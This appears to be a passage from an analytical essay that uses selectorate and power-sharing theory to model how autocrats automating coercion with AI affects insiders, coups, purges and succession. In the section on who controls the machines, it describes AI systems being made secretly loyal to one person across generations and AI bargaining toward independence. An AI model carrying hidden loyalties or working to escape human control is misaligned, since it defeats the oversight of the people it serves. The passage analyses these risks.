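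The power-sharing result also has weak points. Insiders who command the machines or maintain their software can still punish a ruler who stops paying. A modest increase in the ruler's strength can also make a deal with fewer allies easier to keep. Those allies' pay per unit of power then stays at 0.6, as in the earlier example, rather than rising steeply as selectorate theory predicts or collapsing.

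Both frameworks could explain a fall in insiders' pay. Melnick and colleagues found that leaders provide fewer total benefits the longer they rule, while private goods make up a growing share of those benefits. In their model, long-serving insiders accept less because they feel safe, whereas in a power-sharing model they would accept less because they could do nothing about it. An observer would therefore also need to look at dismissals, which should be rare if insiders are safe and common if they are powerless.

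Supporters' pay is hard to observe because official salaries are a small part of it. A general's income, for example, may come from a relative's construction firm. Changes in who receives state contracts and import licences would probably be more informative than the published payroll.

### Who can act before the machines are ready

The basic selectorate model covers what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call "normal everyday challenges by rivals". It holds the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) fixed, so no supporter can foresee a day when the ruler will no longer need them. The later model in *Political Succession* includes coups and purges, so insiders and rulers can strike first, but it doesn't include a date when a new technology arrives.

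Suppose all 50 supporters in the worked example know that machines will replace them after a certain year, whoever is in power by then. In the last year, each compares one final salary with the 20 they would get from the treasury in a coup, so the ruler would have to hand over the entire 1,000 to keep them. A year earlier, 2.9 each is enough, and before that about 2.1, because supporters lose little by postponing a coup that they can still stage later. They should therefore appear loyal until almost the end.

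In the power-sharing models, the allies' last chance to stage a coup can come long before the ruler has all his machines. Suppose a ruler receives his drones in five batches, and each has the same effect as one power grab in the earlier example based on Svolik's model. After two batches, a suspicious sign is no longer enough to justify a coup, and after four, even clear proof of a power grab isn't enough.

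A ruler who understands this will try to hide what the machines are for. He can present drones as a defence against foreign enemies and surveillance software as a tool against corruption, and both descriptions may be partly true. His allies will then find it hard to tell whether he is preparing to replace them or just modernising.

Progress in AI could also shorten the time they have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions continue at roughly their present pace. At ten times the speed, a two-year change would take about ten weeks, and a party committee that meets every three months might not meet at all in that time.

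According to the same paper, progress is likely to speed up most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. If so, software that reads officials' messages may improve sooner than robots that can guard a palace. This order would help the ruler, because it would let him detect plots while a coup could still succeed.

An increase in coup attempts while such a programme is under way would support the power-sharing view. Finding no increase would be weaker evidence against it, because rulers prevent many of the coups they see coming.

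### Which insiders could delay, share or capture the systems

Officers in a military regime are well placed to delay the adoption of AI weapons, since they test and deploy weapons and can keep finding faults in them. They could also share control by giving each service its own drones, but that would make it easier for one service to fight another, which most officers want to avoid.

Rebel movements that won power may manage this better. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that such regimes are durable because leaders had to delegate control to their commanders to win the war, and years of fighting together made later promises believable. A leader and his old commanders might therefore trust one another with separate drone forces. The engineers probably joined after the war, so they would not share this history.

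The leaders of an established party can ask for something less dangerous than weapons, such as access to surveillance reports. They have a good chance of getting it while they still control budgets and appointments. A ruler might instead repress the opposition to compensate party leaders for accepting automation. Kaire, in an interview with Fortune (2026), describes rulers using repression this way when party elites objected to economic reform. The machines that threaten party officials may then harm the opposition first.

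A personalist ruler's clients can do little to delay their replacement by AI, because they have no organisation and often no troops. The danger in these regimes is that one person captures the AI system. Someone has to run it day to day, and the ruler will probably choose a relative or his security chief. That person then knows who is loyal and may be able to give the machines orders.

### Who controls the machines

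The predictions so far mostly assume that the machines obey only the ruler. Suppose they account for 0.2 of all the power in Boix and Svolik's model, governing takes 0.6, and the ruler has 0.1 of his own without them. The outcome depends heavily on who holds that 0.2:

| Who controls the machines | Ruler's own power | Whom a challenger must win over |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler alone | 0.3 | Two thirds of the allies |
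| Ten agencies that support the ruler | 0.1 | Allies with 40 percent of the allies' power, for example all ten agencies |
| One supplier or technical team that supports the ruler | 0.1 | That supplier or team alone |

In Boix and Svolik's account of rebellion, the need for ten agencies to coordinate in secret protects the ruler. A single supplier would not need to coordinate with anyone. A ruler who replaces many officers with one company could therefore become easier to overthrow, even as he depends on fewer people.

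Like the power-sharing models, selectorate theory predicts that essential technicians will be expensive. If nobody else can do the work of the five remaining supporters, W/S for those jobs is 1 and each of the five can demand 200, so together they can demand the whole treasury.

Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems. A company head whose staff is mostly obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, without any other person knowing. The ruler would then believe he was in the first row of the table when he was actually in the last.

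However, a supplier's hold may not last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI. In the model, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while other people lose their leverage earlier. The result concerns bargaining with the AI itself, but a ruler's supplier would be in a similar position, able to make demands for as long as the machines need its chips and repairs.

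Dividing control among agencies protects insiders more reliably than it protects the public. Sania and colleagues found that systems under central executive control often escape formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that no one is held accountable for abuse. Security agencies with their own systems may check the ruler and one another while all still watching the opposition.

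### What happens when the ruler dies

If machines obey one person, it isn't obvious who will control them after that person dies. Selectorate theorists would expect a dying ruler's supporters to start looking for another patron even if his drones still work, because the supporters want income after his death.

Machines could make it safer for a ruler to name an heir. In the earlier example, the heir to a healthy ruler preferred a coup, worth 40, to waiting, worth 15. If a drone guard cuts the coup's chance of success from 40 to 10 percent, the coup is worth 10 and the heir waits.

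But the heir must believe that the machines will obey him after the ruler dies. If he thinks the chance is only even, waiting is worth about 7.6 to him and he goes back to preferring a coup. The ruler could give him the access codes early, but that would again make a coup more likely to succeed. A party or royal family could hold the codes and release them when the ruler dies, but the ruler would then have to share control of the machines with people who could refuse to give it back.

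Succession should therefore remain easier in party regimes and monarchies than in personalist ones. In a personalist regime, whoever is running the system when the ruler dies may have the best claim to succeed him.

### Predictions and the evidence that would count against them

These inferences assume that the ruler alone controls reliable machines and that the selectorate stays large.

| Outcome | Framework | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
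|---|---|---|---|
| Number of insiders | Selectorate | Falls if machines replace people whose support the ruler needed | The ruler still needs as many supporters after machines have taken over their work |
| Number of insiders | Power-sharing | Falls as the ruler's own power grows | The ruler keeps just as many powerful allies although his own power has grown |
| Number of insiders | Regime types | Falls least where an established party controls appointments | Such a party loses its leading members as fast as a personal clique does |
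| Pay of those who remain | Selectorate | Rises steeply for each person, while the total hardly changes | Pay per person falls although a coup could still succeed |
| Pay of those who remain | Power-sharing | Does not rise, and stops if rebellion becomes hopeless | Pay rises several times over although insiders could not remove the ruler |
| Pay of those who remain | Regime types | Junior party officials lose future promotions first | Party careers become more valuable as AI takes over official work |
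| Purges | Selectorate | A sudden purge, then few dismissals as the ruler learns whom to trust | The ruler keeps purging the survivors |
| Purges | Power-sharing | Become more likely once a coup's chance of success has fallen sharply | The ruler leaves weakened insiders in place and keeps his promises to them |
| Purges | Regime types | Most frequent where personalism is already high | Rulers with low personalism scores purge just as often after automation |
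| Coups | Selectorate, with a known date | Supporters stay loyal until just before their replacement | Supporters who know the date rebel years earlier |
| Coups | Power-sharing | More attempts before the machines are ready, and very few afterwards | Insiders with clear proof and a good chance of success do nothing |
| Coups | Regime types | Officers resist earlier and more effectively than personal clients do | Personal clients organise against automation as often as juntas do |
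| Institutions | Selectorate | Freedoms shrink as income from AI replaces taxes on work | Freedoms expand although the coalition is small and AI provides most revenue |
| Institutions | Power-sharing | Councils keep meeting but no longer restrain the ruler | A council repeatedly blocks a ruler whom its members cannot remove |
| Institutions | Regime types | Established parties keep some access to the systems | Such parties lose access as quickly as parties that the ruler founded |
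| Succession | Selectorate | Insiders desert a visibly dying ruler despite his machines | Insiders stay loyal to him with no prospect of income after his death |
| Succession | Power-sharing | An heir waits only if he expects to control the machines | Heirs wait patiently although they doubt that the machines will obey them |
| Succession | Regime types | Personalist regimes still end with the ruler more often than party regimes | Automated personalist regimes survive their rulers' deaths as often as party regimes |
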